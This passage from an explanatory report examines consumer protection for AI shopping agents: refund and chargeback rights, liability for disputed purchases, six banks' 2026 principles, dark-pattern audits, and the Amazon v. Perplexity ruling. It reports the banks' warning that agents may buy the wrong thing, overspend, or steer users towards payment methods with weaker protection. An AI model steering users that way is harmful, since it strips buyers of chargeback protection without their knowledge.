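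EU buyers have another right that fits renewals fairly well. They can ask their bank for a refund within eight weeks if the seller started the payment, their authorisation didn't specify the exact amount, and the amount was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A customer who never saw the price of $42.95 could try this, but it wouldn't help someone who signed a $40 limit and paid $39.95.

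A roaster that sends exactly what the agent ordered is also at risk if the customer then reports fraud. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the merchant will lose the money unless it can show that the customer properly authorised the payment, and nobody has settled what counts as proof when a program paid. The law firm expects merchants to respond by blocking agents with their existing fraud controls. Signed mandates would help an honest merchant prove authorisation, but they would also help defeat a customer who complains that they didn't understand what they signed.

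### The banks' warning

In September 2026, six banks published principles for purchases by agents: Bank of America and Capital One in the US, NatWest in the UK, ING in the Netherlands, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, and ASB Bank in New Zealand. In their report, the banks say customers are keen on the technology but worry that an agent may buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam. They add that customers don't know whether they are protected, or "who they will need to go to if things go wrong", as quoted in Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

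The banks warn that some agents ask for card details and type them into websites, and that agents may steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. A user who lets the agent pick the payment method may lose the option of a chargeback without noticing, which would make a bad purchase harder to undo. The banks also have a commercial interest in giving this warning, because they issue cards and want customers to keep using them.

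The most useful proposal for disputes is a shared record of each purchase. The six banks want an auditable account of what the customer asked for, what authority they gave, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). This would link most of the records in the table above. The six banks also want sellers and banks to know when an agent is involved, and more openness about how agents make decisions.

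The banks plan to discuss these principles with policymakers, but the principles are not binding. Pizzolato (2026) points out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies and other financial technology firms are already going ahead with their own systems. It is still unclear who pays for a bad purchase. The trade body UK Finance (2025) asked regulators to clarify how existing liability rules apply to agents that act for consumers, because an error can spread through several connected agents and become hard to trace.

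### How outsiders caught tricks on web pages

A single buyer will probably ignore a $4 extra, but finding the same extra in a thousand shops is enough for a news story or a lawsuit. For twenty years, much of the pressure on deceptive shops has come from outsiders who could open the same pages as any customer and record what they saw.

In 2019, ProPublica's reporters entered the details of invented low-income workers into TurboTax, the American tax software. These workers should have been able to file for free, but the reporters recorded screens that led them to paid versions. They also found code meant to keep search engines from listing the free version's page. In 2022, TurboTax's owner, Intuit, agreed to pay $141 million to customers in a settlement with all 50 states.

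The European Commission and national authorities reported in January 2023 that 148 of the 399 online shops they checked used at least one of three dark patterns: fake countdown timers, designs that push people towards a choice, and hidden information. Twenty-three of the shops hid information in ways that led people into subscriptions.

The largest early search for dark patterns was automated. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Chicago wrote a program that visited about 53,000 product pages on about 11,000 popular shopping sites. It chose a size or colour, put the product in the cart and went to checkout, as a customer would, and saved the text shown along the way. Software then grouped similar text, and the researchers read through the groups to decide which were dark patterns.

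The researchers found 1,818 instances of such designs on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those they checked, and found them more often on popular sites. On 183 sites the messages were plainly deceptive. Some countdown timers ran out without any change to the offer. Some notices of other customers' purchases came from code that picked names or numbers at random, which the researchers could see because the code ran in the visitor's browser. They also identified 22 companies that supplied ready-made versions of these designs to shops.

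Nearly three quarters of the instances were low-stock messages, countdown timers or notices about other shoppers. The program found only 7 products added to a cart without asking, 5 hidden costs and 14 hidden subscriptions. These tricks may be rarer, but the method was also poor at finding them because it read only text and didn't complete any purchases. Mathur and colleagues treated their totals as a minimum.

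### What an audit of structured interfaces would need

This search mostly missed the tricks that shops can still use in a structured interface, where an auditor could in some ways catch them more easily. A program could request one product from each of a thousand shops and flag every cart that comes back with two. Because a few companies supply tools to so many shops, checking one company's standard tools would cover tens of thousands of shops.

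An auditor would have to test purchases as well as read the list of tools, because the tools' descriptions could be accurate while their replies leave out a fee. The auditor would have to fill carts, give delivery addresses and continue as far as payment, then compare the total with the one on the shop's ordinary page at the same moment. The auditor would also have to pay for some orders to find out whether a renewal follows. Since shops can answer different agents differently, the auditor would have to repeat the tests while looking like the agents that customers use.

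Mathur and colleagues could also read the code that generated fake recent purchases on a web page, an advantage the auditor would lose. If a shop's server generates them instead and returns them in a field called "recent_sales", an outsider sees only a number. Repeated calls might reveal that the number is random, but proving it could require access to the server.

A buyer sees the agent's summary, which varies by user and conversation, so there is no public page for a reporter to photograph. Researchers could open accounts and place test orders, or ask volunteers to donate their logs. They would still have to estimate what happened in other conversations. The platform could check every order it has handled, but it has little reason to publish the results.

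Regulators are best placed to get both sides. Consumer authorities in the EU can make test purchases under a false identity and demand records from companies, and the FTC can also demand documents. But regulators have far fewer staff than there are shops, and they have often relied on researchers and journalists to show them where to look.

### Who may send an agent to a shop

Outsiders can test a shop only if it lets their software in. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that many merchants already turn away programs that identify themselves, so an auditor whose software does so may see less than anyone else. The most important legal dispute about this kind of access is Amazon's case against Perplexity over Comet.

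The dispute over Perplexity's AI shopping agent became public in November 2025, according to Campbell's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the Ninth Circuit lifted the preliminary injunction, a temporary order that had kept the agent out, on August 4, 2026, because it found Amazon unlikely to prove a breach of anti-hacking laws. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

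Amazon called the agent "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. No newer decision seems to have changed that. The ruling concerned only the injunction, so the lawsuit can continue, and Amazon may still win on other evidence or grounds.

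For now, a company that runs an agent on a user's instructions has a good defense against a charge of hacking in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. The ruling is preliminary and concerns computer intrusion, so it cannot support the summary in PPC Land's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) that no statute lets retailers bar this traffic. Amazon may still try to block the agent by technical means, and the ruling does not require shops to offer agents any tools.

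Researchers have some legal protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that academics would not be committing a crime under the federal hacking law if they tested job sites for discrimination using fake accounts that broke the sites' terms. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought that collecting data from public pages probably didn't break that law either. But hiQ, a data company, later lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had breached the site's terms of use. A shop that requires a key and a contract before anyone can call its tools has a stronger claim for breach than one with an open website, and its contract could forbid audits.

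Access also affects who can help a buyer after a bad purchase. An independent agent can keep its own log, compare the order with other shops' offers and file the return. American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* reports that a JPMorgan Payments executive expects fully autonomous purchases to appear first on merchants' websites, with the merchants' own agents. The coffee shop would then run the store, the tools and the agent, so a buyer who wanted to know why one bag became a subscription would have to ask the shop for the log.
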